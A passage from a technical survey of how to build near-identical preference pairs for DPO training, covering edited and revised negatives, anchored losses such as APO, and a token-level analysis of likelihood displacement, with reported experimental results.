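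Simple replacements may also be too easy to spot. If many of the false versions contain an added "not", a clumsy phrase or a name from another conversation, a model can learn to reject them for that reason rather than for the factual error. Saakyan and colleagues point out that their replacements go beyond obvious signs such as "not" and include verbs, nouns and adjectives.

Gupta and colleagues compared simple replacements with mask-and-fill for training BERT classifiers. The simple replacements were swapped pronouns, names and numbers, negated sentences, and inserted noise. The test used wrong replies that people wrote to stay close to the conversation's topic. Classifiers trained with simple replacements were right 77.2% of the time, no better than the 77.8% with random replies. Accuracy was 87.5% with mask-and-fill and 91.2% with wrong replies written by people.

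The researchers think the result was poor because simple swaps produce only a few of the many ways a reply can be wrong. The same swaps did better when the researchers compared the classifiers' scores with human ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them from real dialogue systems. The rank correlation was 0.39 for the swaps, 0.36 for mask-and-fill and 0.31 for random replies. Gupta and colleagues think this is because real systems more often make the factual slips and contradictions that the swaps imitate. Simple swaps can apparently teach a model about the errors they contain, but little about other errors.

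### Clinical summaries

*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used edited summaries as rejected responses to make models' summaries of hospital records more accurate. The preferred responses were reference summaries from a set of 5,000 training examples. To make each rejected response, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 listed edits that each added or omitted information, then applied them to produce a plausible but less accurate summary. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on the pairs with DPO and compared them with the same models after SFT on the reference summaries.

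In the table, ROUGE-L measures how much wording a model's summary shares with the reference summary, and the next column compares their medical terms. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which medical students found the DPO model's summary more accurate than the SFT model's.

| Model and training | ROUGE-L | Medical terms (F1) | Preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SFT | 34.51 | 31.83 | |
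| GPT-2, DPO with GPT-3.5's edits | 34.70 | 32.82 | 62% |
| GPT-2, DPO with GPT-4's edits | 37.35 | 34.76 | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B, SFT | 38.03 | 35.47 | |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO with GPT-3.5's edits | 38.15 | 36.30 | 60% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO with GPT-4's edits | 40.47 | 36.82 | 60% |

DPO beat SFT on every measure, but two medical students reviewed only 50 summaries, so a preference of 60% could easily be due to chance. The automatic scores come from 128 test records. Both models were weak even for 2024, and a stronger model would make fewer of the mistakes these edits target.

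Models trained on GPT-4's edits did better than those trained on GPT-3.5's, perhaps because GPT-4's edits were smaller. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, summaries edited by GPT-4 scored 0.86 against the originals, while those edited by GPT-3.5 scored 0.55. But more of GPT-4's edits introduced a real error, which could also explain the difference, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

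### Explanations with the right answer

An edit can also damage an explanation without changing its conclusion. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) found that language models that can run Python code while solving competition mathematics problems often use the code in place of an argument. For example, a model might check many cases by computer and present the resulting pattern as proven. The final answer can still be right, so a rejected response with a wrong answer would not represent this fault.

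The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 600 problems. For the preferred solutions, they told the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the answer mathematically. To make the rejected solutions, they took the two longest passages that directly followed a block of code and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each twice. They told it to use fewer reasoning steps and rely more on the computed results, without changing the code or its output. They kept only rewrites with the same intermediate and final results, and only pairs in which both solutions reached the correct answer.

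They then ran DPO for one pass over the data, with $\beta$ set to 0.5, and tested the model on 1,000 other problems:

| GPT-4.1 with code | Correct answers (%) | Reference steps missing (%) | Preferred to the untrained model (%) | Score for individual steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.0 | 49.9 | | 85.9 |
| Prompt to reason mathematically | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| DPO | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

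GPT-5 judged which solution had fewer errors and which steps of the reference solution were missing. All the reasoning measures cover only problems the model answered correctly. The DPO model wrote fuller arguments and got six more problems right, which is too few to count as an improvement in accuracy. A separate model that scores individual steps rated the DPO model's solutions slightly lower than before.

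The rewriting prompt suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so DPO may have taught GPT-4.1 partly to avoid those phrases. That can't be the whole effect, because the count of missing steps, which doesn't depend on such wording, fell by 3.3 points. More importantly, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give no result for a model trained only on the preferred solutions. SFT alone might have produced much of the same gain, as it did in the RISE experiments on mathematics.

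### Image descriptions

Models that describe pictures often mention objects that are typical of a scene but absent from the picture, such as a sink in a kitchen. An edited negative can reproduce this error by adding such an object to a correct description.

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) edited individual phrases in correct image descriptions, which Gemini Vision Pro had written from the images and their existing annotations. They replaced objects, attributes, actions or locations, for example changing "a young man in a white shirt" to "a young woman in a black dress". Some replacements came from lists of things that often occur together, and others from a language model's suggestions. The final set of 21,500 pairs also included a small number of yes-or-no questions with reversed answers.

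They did not use DPO. Their loss compares only the altered phrases, and for each one it is

$$-\log \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_h}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the correct phrase and $p_h$ that of the false phrase, each given the image, the instruction and the words before it. If the model gives the correct phrase a probability of 0.6 and the false one 0.2, the loss is 0.288. If the false phrase has a probability of 0.001 instead, the loss is about 0.002 and the pair has almost no effect. In DPO, the margin starts at zero for every pair, so at the first step an absurd error gets the same weight as a plausible one.

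Another term in the loss kept the model close to its starting point. After training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned an object that was not in the image fell from 50.0% to 41.4%. Its descriptions also became about 8% shorter, which may explain part of the drop. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the share fell only from 47.2% to 45.4%.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) used DPO in a method they call POVID, described in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 correct answers from LLaVA's training data and had GPT-4V insert errors. In descriptions, GPT-4V added objects that often occur in similar scenes, changed the relationships between objects or altered attributes such as colour. In answers with reasoning, it put errors in the reasoning and changed the conclusion only where the new reasoning required it.

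After three passes over these pairs, a further stage of training added errors from LLaVA-1.5-7B itself. The researchers blurred the image with random noise, which makes the model rely more on what usually appears together. Given the words "there are a knife and", for example, the noise could make "fork" more likely than "plate", the object actually in the picture. With $g$ again standing for a gain in log-probability, the loss in this stage was

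$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha\, g_w - \beta_1\, g_{\text{edit}} - \beta_2\, g_{\text{noise}}\big)$$

The edited answer and the answer prompted by the noisy image were both rejected responses, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each part.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, edited images rather than text. They covered up an object until an object detector could no longer find it, then had the model describe the edited image ten times. If at least five descriptions mentioned the missing object, they used the image for training. The model then wrote descriptions one sentence at a time, and the researchers looked for openings that it had continued in two ways, once with an accurate sentence and once with a sentence naming an object that the detector could not find. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the accurate sentence.

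The model wrote the rejected sentence from scratch, so it is strictly a sampled negative. But the pair has one of the main advantages of an edit, because the two descriptions are identical up to the sentence with the error. The design comes from SENTINEL, a 2025 method that did not cover up objects. Yang and colleagues tested all three methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the table, the Object HalBench and AMBER columns give the share of descriptions with false content, and the other two give accuracy on general questions about images.

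| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER (%) | VQAv2 (%) | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 78.5 | 58.2 |
| POVID | 33.4 | 28.7 | 77.2 | 56.6 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 14.6 | 78.4 | 58.2 |
| HII-DPO | 4.0 | 13.5 | 77.8 | 58.2 |

POVID helped much less than the two methods that use the model's own sentences. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because the methods also differ in their images, their preferred responses and the length of text they compare. SENTINEL's results suggest that most of HII-DPO's advantage over POVID comes from something other than covering up objects. Covering up objects made a clearer difference on a test of about 800 images that also had objects covered up. The untrained model mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions of these images, compared with 38.8% after SENTINEL and 18.8% after HII-DPO.

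*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, changing only the source of the false captions and keeping the training method the same. Captions reflecting the model's own tendencies worked better than captions GPT-4o wrote in the manner of Sarkar and colleagues, for both false objects and false actions. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' experiments with multiplication and Sudoku, models learned to recognize injected errors but often missed their own. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, however, invented errors worked better than a model's own. For image descriptions at least, it seems wise to find out which objects a model tends to invent before choosing what to insert.

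### Checking an edited negative

A developer who edits free text needs to know whether the result is false, fluent and consistent with the rest of the response, and whether the intended error is the only difference. Most available measurements test whether the result is false.

Mishra and colleagues had a doctor and two medical students examine the edits to ten clinical summaries. They judged that only 54% of GPT-4's edits and 33% of GPT-3.5's introduced an error of the intended kind. Omissions succeeded about 71% of the time for both models, but additions succeeded only 35% of the time for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5. The judges rated the edited summary as more factual than the original in only about 7% of comparisons, so the preference labels were mostly right, although many of the changes were harmless. DPO does not distinguish harmless changes from errors, and it lowers the probability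 of the whole edited summary.

For images, Yang and colleagues found that a model produced less false content when they checked that each object in its training images was fully covered. When they covered each object only once, parts of it sometimes remained visible and the detector could still find it, which blurred the distinction between accurate and false sentences. The model trained on those pairs had false content in 9.2% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 4.0% when they repeated the covering until the detector found nothing. The rate was 7.2% with a looser threshold for recognizing objects and 9.3% with a stricter one. The researchers attribute the first result to wrong labels and the second to a less varied set of images.

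The filter that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues applied to mathematics solutions confirms that the results have stayed the same, but not that the reasoning has become worse, so a rewrite that removed only unnecessary detail would pass.

Automatic fluency checks are easy to run but imperfect. Gupta and colleagues generated up to four fills for each reply and used GPT-2's scores to choose among them, yet one of their published examples begins "You can't force me for to do that." Saakyan and colleagues chose replacements by contradiction score, and one of theirs turns "are not fit for purpose" into "are good fit for purpose". In POVID's later stage, the model chooses each rejected token based on the preceding words of the preferred response, so the chosen tokens may not form coherent text. Broken grammar makes the rejected response easy for a model to recognize, and a model that already writes well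 has little to learn from avoiding such errors.

Consistency is harder to check, and these studies give no figures for it. An inserted object may have to appear in several places. In one of POVID's examples, the picture shows two men in a small boat with a television, and GPT-4V adds fishing poles to the description. It mentions the poles again at the end, where the original commented only on the television. A program that replaced a single phrase would not have made the second change. One solution is to end the response at the error, as RISE does with edited steps in mathematics and HII-DPO does with sentences. For longer responses, a developer could use a contradiction classifier like the one in COVID-Fact to compare the altered sentence with each of the others.

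In the boat example, GPT-4V added the poles but also changed "leisurely activity" to "relaxing day on the water", which has no bearing on accuracy. Measures of shared wording, such as the ROUGE scores that Mishra and colleagues report, show how much the text changed but not whether the changes were needed. Even when two responses share an opening, sentences written separately after it can differ in length and style as well as in the objects they name.

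A direct test is to train a small classifier to tell edited responses from originals without access to the image or source text. If it succeeds on new pairs, the edits probably share a feature that a model could learn instead of the facts. That feature could be an odd phrase, a missing step, or a real pattern in the false descriptions, such as always naming the most typical object in a scene. Someone would have to read some of the pairs to find out which.

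## Improving a weak answer instead of damaging a good one

A developer can also make a close pair by starting from a flawed response and having it corrected. The corrected version becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one. If the model being trained had written 48 + 24 = 62 itself, changing the 62 to 72 would give the same pair as in the earlier clips example, but with an error that the model actually makes.

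D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this in August 2024 with a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection covering many subjects, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer. The researchers instructed it to act as a teacher and make minimal improvements to a student's answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, copying everything that needed no correction. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which mostly happened when GPT-4-turbo misunderstood the task.

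In one example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two, and the revision corrects it to three. The revision also adds a remark about the city's iconic status as a culinary capital, which has nothing to do with the mistake.

"Minimal" is a loose description of these revisions, because on average only 43% of the distinct tokens in a pair appear in both responses. RISE, by comparison, changes around ten tokens in a step. A revision is only slightly closer to Llama's answer than a second answer sampled from Llama would be.

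### Four sets of pairs from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts to test whether revision helps. After filtering, each dataset had 29,000 to 32,000 pairs.

| Dataset | Preferred response | Rejected response | Shared tokens (%) | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions (CLAIR) | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.1 | 1,108 |
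| Judged samples | The better of two answers by Llama | The worse of the two | 39.1 | 1,258 |
| Other models' answers | The better of two answers by other models | The worse of the two | 18.1 | 1,203 |
| Unrevised stronger answers | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.4 | 1,607 |

GPT-4-turbo judged Llama's samples, and UltraFeedback supplied the ratings of other models' answers. About 80% of the preferred answers in that third dataset came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A revision might help simply by training Llama on a stronger model's work, so the unrevised answers serve as a control.

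### The anchored losses

The quality of the preferred responses matters because DPO does not control whether they become more or less likely. Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset score 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones score 6, but the model already writes answers that score 9. Making the preferred responses more likely could then make the model worse.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore proposed anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of losses that specify which way each probability should move. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again standing for the gains in log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses, the two main versions are

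$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta g_w) + \sigma(\beta g_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\beta g_w) - \sigma\big(\beta(g_w - g_l)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits cases where the preferred responses are better than what the model usually writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more. It is the better fit when the preferred responses are worse than the model's own.

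The difference shows up when two outcomes have the same margin. In this example $\beta$ is 0.1 and the margin is 20 in both columns:

| Loss | Preferred gains 5, rejected loses 15 | Preferred loses 10, rejected loses 30 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| APO-zero | −0.440 | −0.222 |
| APO-down | −0.258 | −0.612 |

Training minimizes the loss, so APO-zero favours the outcome on the left, APO-down favours the one on the right, and DPO is indifferent.

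The gradients also differ: DPO always gives the upward push on the preferred response the same weight as the downward push on the rejected one, while in APO-zero each push weakens as that response's probability moves away from its starting point. For the outcome on the right, the upward push has more than four times the weight of the downward push because the rejected response's probability has already fallen so far. APO-zero therefore mainly pushes the preferred response's probability back up, much as the likelihood term does in RISE.

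Another version, APO-up, adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards increases in the preferred response's probability. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports that this made training much more stable.

### Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama for 18 passes over each dataset and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. On the June 2024 version, which has 988 questions, Llama scored 41.45% before training and GPT-4-turbo scored about 17 points more. The table gives the change in points at the best of the 18 checkpoints. The SFT column shows the results of training on the preferred responses alone and includes a correction from the paper's 2025 journal version.

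| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.95 |
| Judged samples | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| Other models' answers | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
| Unrevised stronger answers | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |

Revisions gave the best result with APO-zero, but with DPO they did much worse than judged samples. Making the responses more similar to each other was evidently not enough on this test, and the benefit depended on the loss function.

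The likely reason is that Llama initially gave GPT-4-turbo's revisions a low probability. On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and then like APO-down, so for most of training it was not steering Llama towards the better text. This mattered less for judged samples, where the preferred answer was only slightly better than Llama's average. APO-down did best on the other models' answers, as expected, since the preferred responses there were mostly weaker than Llama's own.

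The better evidence for close contrast comes from comparing the revisions with the unrevised answers. Both datasets had the same prompts, the same source of rejected responses, and preferred text written by GPT-4-turbo, yet the revisions did better by 5.55 points with DPO and by 9.35 with APO-zero. SFT on the unrevised answers raised Llama's score by 2.45 points, so they were not bad training material in themselves. They did harm only when training contrasted them with Llama's answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think that the model then learned from differences irrelevant to quality, which fits Geng and colleagues' finding that DPO can greatly amplify a small difference in the number of headings.

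### How far to trust the comparison

The score of the best of 18 checkpoints is inflated, because the researchers chose that checkpoint using the test itself. Across all checkpoints, training with revisions raised the average score by 2.93 points with APO-zero and lowered it by 1.68 with DPO, while training with unrevised answers lowered it by 6.94 with DPO.

APO-zero's lead over DPO was much smaller on a second version of MixEval-Hard, from August 2024, which has different questions. At the best checkpoint, training on revisions raised the score by 5.95 points with APO-zero and 5.05 with DPO, a gap of 0.9 points compared with 7.1 on the June version. The June figures alone are therefore not enough to conclude that DPO cannot learn from revisions. DPO on judged samples gained 5.20 points. Training on unrevised answers with DPO still lowered the score, by 3.10 points.

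The gain of 7.65 points was also uneven. More than half came from trivia questions, on which Llama's score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, its score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers and a formula corrects for their length, judged samples gained 7.63 points with APO-down, more than the 5.08 points revisions gained with APO-zero.

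Revision did not keep length fixed either. Llama's answers were an average of 966 characters longer after DPO on revisions and 341 longer after DPO on judged samples. The request for more engaging answers may have encouraged this. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell the reviser not to add length.

The datasets differed in more than closeness. A revision keeps the plan of Llama's answer, so it may improve on that answer less than a fresh one from GPT-4-turbo would. The advantage of revisions could come partly from this smaller gap in quality. Comparing revisions with judged samples has the opposite problem, because the revisions are closer and also come from a stronger model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say it is unclear how much revision would be best, and propose making versions of the dataset with progressively more revision. A version with only a few changed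 tokens would show whether their result applies to edits as small as those in RISE.

APO-zero can work without close pairs. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes using it to train the open 3B-parameter model SmolLM3. Some of the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, with no revision. APO-zero raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 15 to 20 points over SFT, and it had the best overall results on other tests among the losses Hugging Face tried. The unrevised pairs may have done no damage partly because the rejected responses did not come from the model being trained, whereas in CLAIR's control they did.

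### Rewriting towards a known answer

In BMC (bridging and modeling correlations), Jiang and colleagues gave the editing model a better answer to work from, whereas GPT-4-turbo had to identify the faults in Llama's answers without one. They started with an ordinary preference pair and had GPT-4 change as few words of the rejected response as possible to bring it into line with the preferred one. The edited response then replaced the original preferred response in training.

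For question answering and mathematics, the rejected responses came from the model being trained, Llama-2-7B after SFT, and the reference answers came from its training data. GPT-4 could also report that a response was already good enough, and the researchers dropped those pairs, which were 31% of the question-answering pairs and 43% of the mathematics pairs. For general instructions, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where both responses came from other models.

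BMC also changes the loss, giving extra weight to the margin's terms for tokens that differ between the two responses. For a changed token to which the policy assigns probability $p$, the weight is

$$\lambda = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p},\, \delta\right)$$

Unchanged tokens keep a weight of 1. The constant $\delta$, which the researchers set between 2 and 3, caps the extra weight on changed tokens. If $\delta$ is 3, a changed token with a probability of 0.8 has a weight of 2.25, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 4. Training treats the weights as constants, so the policy cannot reduce its loss by changing them.

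The formula is the same for both responses, but the reasons for using it differ. In the preferred response, a low probability suggests that the model has not yet learned the correction. In the rejected response, Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage tends to be unlikely and the tokens after it likely. If a model wrongly writes "New York", for example, the mistake lies in "New", because "York" is almost certain to follow. The weights therefore concentrate the penalty where the error begins. But they also penalize most the tokens that the model was already unlikely to write, which may be a poor use of training if the model would hardly ever make that error.

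The table shows the effect of the rewriting and the weights, separately and together. Each of the first two columns gives average accuracy over four tests. The last column gives Llama-3-8B's win rate against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| Pairs and loss | Question answering (%) | Mathematics (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 |
| Original pairs, DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
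| Original pairs, weighted loss | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Rewritten pairs, DPO | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Rewritten pairs, weighted loss | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

Rewriting helped more than weighting in every column, and it helped even when the loss was plain DPO. Together with the August results for CLAIR, this suggests that training on improved answers does not require an anchored loss. However, the gains in mathematics were small and the models were weak. Llama-2-7B solved only about 12% of the MATH problems. On Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger model, the full method scored 45.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.3% for DPO.

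Llama-3-8B's answers were also about a quarter shorter after training on the rewritten pairs than after training on the original ones. CLAIR had the opposite effect on length. On Arena-Hard, another test in which a language model compares answers, the win rate was 17.6% with DPO on the original pairs, 16.8% with DPO on the rewritten pairs and 18.1% with the full method. The reported win rates are not corrected for length, so the model may have lost some comparisons because its answers were shorter.

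Shared text alone does not make a pair of responses more useful for training. Jiang and colleagues also gave the SFT model the beginning of each preferred response and used the model's continuation as the rejected response. DPO on these pairs scored 60.9% on question answering and 15.2% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly worse than DPO on the original pairs. The researchers think the shared openings created only a superficial link between the two responses. A continuation may also be good, whereas a rewritten response contains GPT-4's attempted correction.

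Closer pairs did not always work better either. The researchers divided UltraFeedback into six equal parts by edit distance and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each. Before rewriting, the closest pairs led to an AlpacaEval 2 score of 7.7%, the most distant to 7.9%, and those in the third part to 10.5%. Rewriting brought the responses closer together and improved the score for every part. This suggests that removing irrelevant differences works better than selecting pairs that are already similar, although the parts also contained different prompts.

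The UltraFeedback responses still differed substantially after rewriting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edit distance in the closest part fell from 0.57 to 0.45, so BMC's results provide little evidence about pairs whose responses differ by only one number.

### Improving and damaging compared

Jiang and colleagues tested both improving weak answers and damaging good ones on the same data. To damage the good answers, they had a language model edit each preferred response into a worse one, either with or without the original rejected response as a guide. All rows of the table use the weighted loss.

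| Pairs | Question answering (%) | Mathematics (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no editing | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Rejected response improved, with guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Rejected response improved, no guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Preferred response damaged, with guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Preferred response damaged, no guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

Improving a weak answer worked better than damaging a good one, most clearly on AlpacaEval 2, where the advantage was 3.5 points. On question answering the difference was only half a point, which could easily be chance, and damaged answers still helped. In mathematics, damaged answers did no better than the original pairs, perhaps because Jiang and colleagues, unlike Xu and colleagues in RISE, did not ask for specific errors.

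Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at imitating subtle mistakes because they have been trained to write well. As evidence, they used a model to score similarity of meaning. The improved responses scored 0.88 against the original preferred ones, while the damaged responses scored only 0.73 against the original rejected ones. This shows that the damaged text did not reproduce the original errors, but a rejected response made by editing can be useful without reproducing them.

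Another possible explanation is that improving a weak answer keeps that answer as the rejected response, which makes the rejected response on-policy, meaning the model being trained wrote it and so tends to assign it a high probability. Training then acts on text that the model would produce. But this cannot explain the AlpacaEval 2 result, because other models wrote both responses in those pairs.

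The drawback of improving a weak answer is that the preferred response is usually off-policy. After training on CLAIR's revisions, Llama still gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the revisions, even though the margin had grown in the revisions' favor. RISE's preferred responses, by contrast, are correct solutions that the model wrote itself.

Preferred responses that the model is unlikely to write can cause problems. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model, Index SLM, to refuse unsafe requests, with its own answers as the rejected responses. When the preferred refusals came from a human-written collection and had low probability under the model, it refused too often and lost other abilities. When the developers used a system prompt to have the model write the refusals itself, it learned to refuse without these side effects. A developer who wants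 to improve weak answers could similarly have the model revise its own text, provided it can find the faults.

*Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) argues that two responses sampled from the same model are often so similar in style and meaning that they provide little training signal. This is less of a concern if someone has deliberately corrected or inserted an error, because the two responses then differ in at least one way that matters.

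Improving a weak answer requires an editor that is better than the model being trained or has a good answer to consult. In BMC, access to a good answer mattered more than the choice of editor. Replacing GPT-4 with the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points, while editing without the good answer lowered it by 2.6. Damaging also requires a good answer, but the editor only has to make that answer worse, so damaging is the easier option for a developer whose model is already the best available.

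The two methods also apply to different prompts. A correction is most useful where the model fails. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), for example, samples two solutions to each mathematics problem and uses a corrected solution as the preferred response when both are wrong. If both are right, it discards the problem. Damaging a correct solution could still produce a pair from such a problem. This method can also supply errors too rare to collect by sampling, such as a missing security check in a program.

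Improving a weak answer targets errors the model makes, roughly as often as it makes them, which avoids the mismatch Wu and colleagues found with injected errors. But it works only for errors the editor notices, and an editor that must revise every answer will also change answers with nothing wrong in them. BMC lets the editor leave a good response alone, a simple safeguard that CLAIR's instructions lack.

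The harm from a failed edit depends on whether the edit was meant to improve or damage the answer. If an editor adds a false statement while improving an answer, the statement ends up in the preferred response, and APO-zero will directly make it more likely. If an edit meant to damage an answer changes nothing important, training makes an acceptable response less likely. Neither D'Oosterlinck and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report how many of their revisions were correct, so a developer using either method should check a sample of the preferred responses for new errors.

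## What DPO does when the two responses are nearly identical

When two responses are nearly identical, DPO can make the correct one less likely, as some researchers worry, because of what happens at the edited token and in the words after it. Splitting the loss by token shows that the text before the edit does not dilute the training signal, despite concerns that near-identical responses would do so.

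### The loss, token by token

In the clips pair, suppose that 72 and 62 are single tokens. Let $c$ be the prompt plus the response up to the changed number, $a$ the token 72, $b$ the token 62, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the tokens that follow in both responses. The log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one is

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid c)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid c, a, s_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid c, b, s_{<i})}$$

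The margin is this quantity minus its value under the reference model, which is a constant.

The tokens before the edit are missing from the formula because their terms cancel exactly at every step of training.

At the edit, the formula compares two tokens in one context. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$, and it has an output vector $W_v$ of the same length for every token $v$. The inner product of the two (multiply the matching entries and add the results) is the token's score, or logit. The model then exponentiates all the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. Both candidates share that total, so it cancels too:

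$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid c)} = \langle h,\, W_a - W_b \rangle$$

DPO can increase this term by moving the hidden state in the direction $W_a - W_b$. This direction does not depend on the probability the model assigned to 62.

For the tokens that follow the edit, the formula compares the probabilities of the same words in different contexts. Suppose the policy gives 72 a probability of 0.90 and 62 a probability of 0.01, and gives "clips" 0.95 after 72 and 0.90 after 62. The edited token then contributes $\log(0.90/0.01) = 4.50$ to the difference in log-probability between the two responses, and "clips" contributes only $\log(0.95/0.90) = 0.05$.

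Later words matter more when the edit leaves an inconsistency. Suppose the editor changed the sum but forgot to change the last line, so both responses end with "The answer is 72". The final 72 is likely after the correct sum and unlikely after the wrong one, so its term is large. DPO would also lower the probability of writing 72 after a line that gives the sum as 62, which would train the model not to recover from its mistake.

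### Whether shared text dilutes the update

Because the terms for text before the edit cancel, that text doesn't cause the wasted updates that Fodeh and colleagues worry about. Twenty more correct lines before Natalia's total would add nothing to the loss, and they wouldn't weaken the signal from the total, because DPO sums the token terms instead of averaging them. A variant that divides each log-probability by the response's length would weaken that signal.

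The worry applies more to text after the edit. When the chosen response has 72 and the rejected one has 62, DPO raises the probability of each later word after 72 and lowers it after 62, although neither change has anything to do with arithmetic. The gradients from these later words do not shrink the gradient at the edited token, but they act on the same parameters and can work against it.

The probability of the shared opening can also change, even though DPO doesn't directly raise or lower it. The same parameters produce every token, so an update that changes the probability of the total can also make "In May Natalia sold" more or less likely. This would change the log-probability of both responses equally and leave the margin the same.

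### Gradient entanglement

The DPO loss depends only on the margin (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*), so both responses can become less likely. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy that minimizes the DPO loss still minimizes it if the probability of every response in the training data is cut to a tenth and the freed probability goes to any responses outside that data.

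This proves that likelihood displacement is possible but not that it will occur. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when it does. Their result uses the gradient of each response's log-probability, which lists how strongly that log-probability responds to a small increase in each of the model's parameters. Write $\nabla_w$ for the preferred response's gradient and $\nabla_l$ for the rejected one's. One small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_w - \nabla_l$, so the two log-probabilities change by approximately

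$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2 - \langle\nabla_w, \nabla_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle\nabla_w, \nabla_l\rangle - \lVert\nabla_l\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the current margin, and $\lVert\nabla\rVert^2$ is the inner product of a gradient with itself. The preferred response becomes more likely only if its squared gradient norm exceeds the inner product of the two gradients. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

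With two parameters, let $\nabla_w = (2, 1)$ and $\nabla_l = (3, 1)$. The squared norms are 5 and 10, and the inner product is 7. The preferred response's log-probability changes by $5 - 7 = -2$ units and the rejected one's by $7 - 10 = -3$. Both fall, but the margin grows by 1. If the norms were swapped, both responses would become more likely, which is a problem when the rejected response is something the model should never write.

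Displacement requires the rejected response's gradient to be larger than the preferred response's, as well as similar to it. The inner product of the two gradients cannot exceed the product of their norms, so if the norms are equal, the preferred response cannot lose probability. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response's gradient was often larger. This is likely because a token's gradient tends to be larger when the model assigns the token a low probability, and rejected text is often less probable than preferred text.

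When the rejected response is an edited copy of the chosen one, a long shared opening makes the two gradients look very similar because it adds the same component to both. But that component's squared norm appears in both $\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2$ and $\langle\nabla_w, \nabla_l\rangle$, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. High similarity between the gradients is therefore a poor warning sign if it comes mostly from text before the edit.

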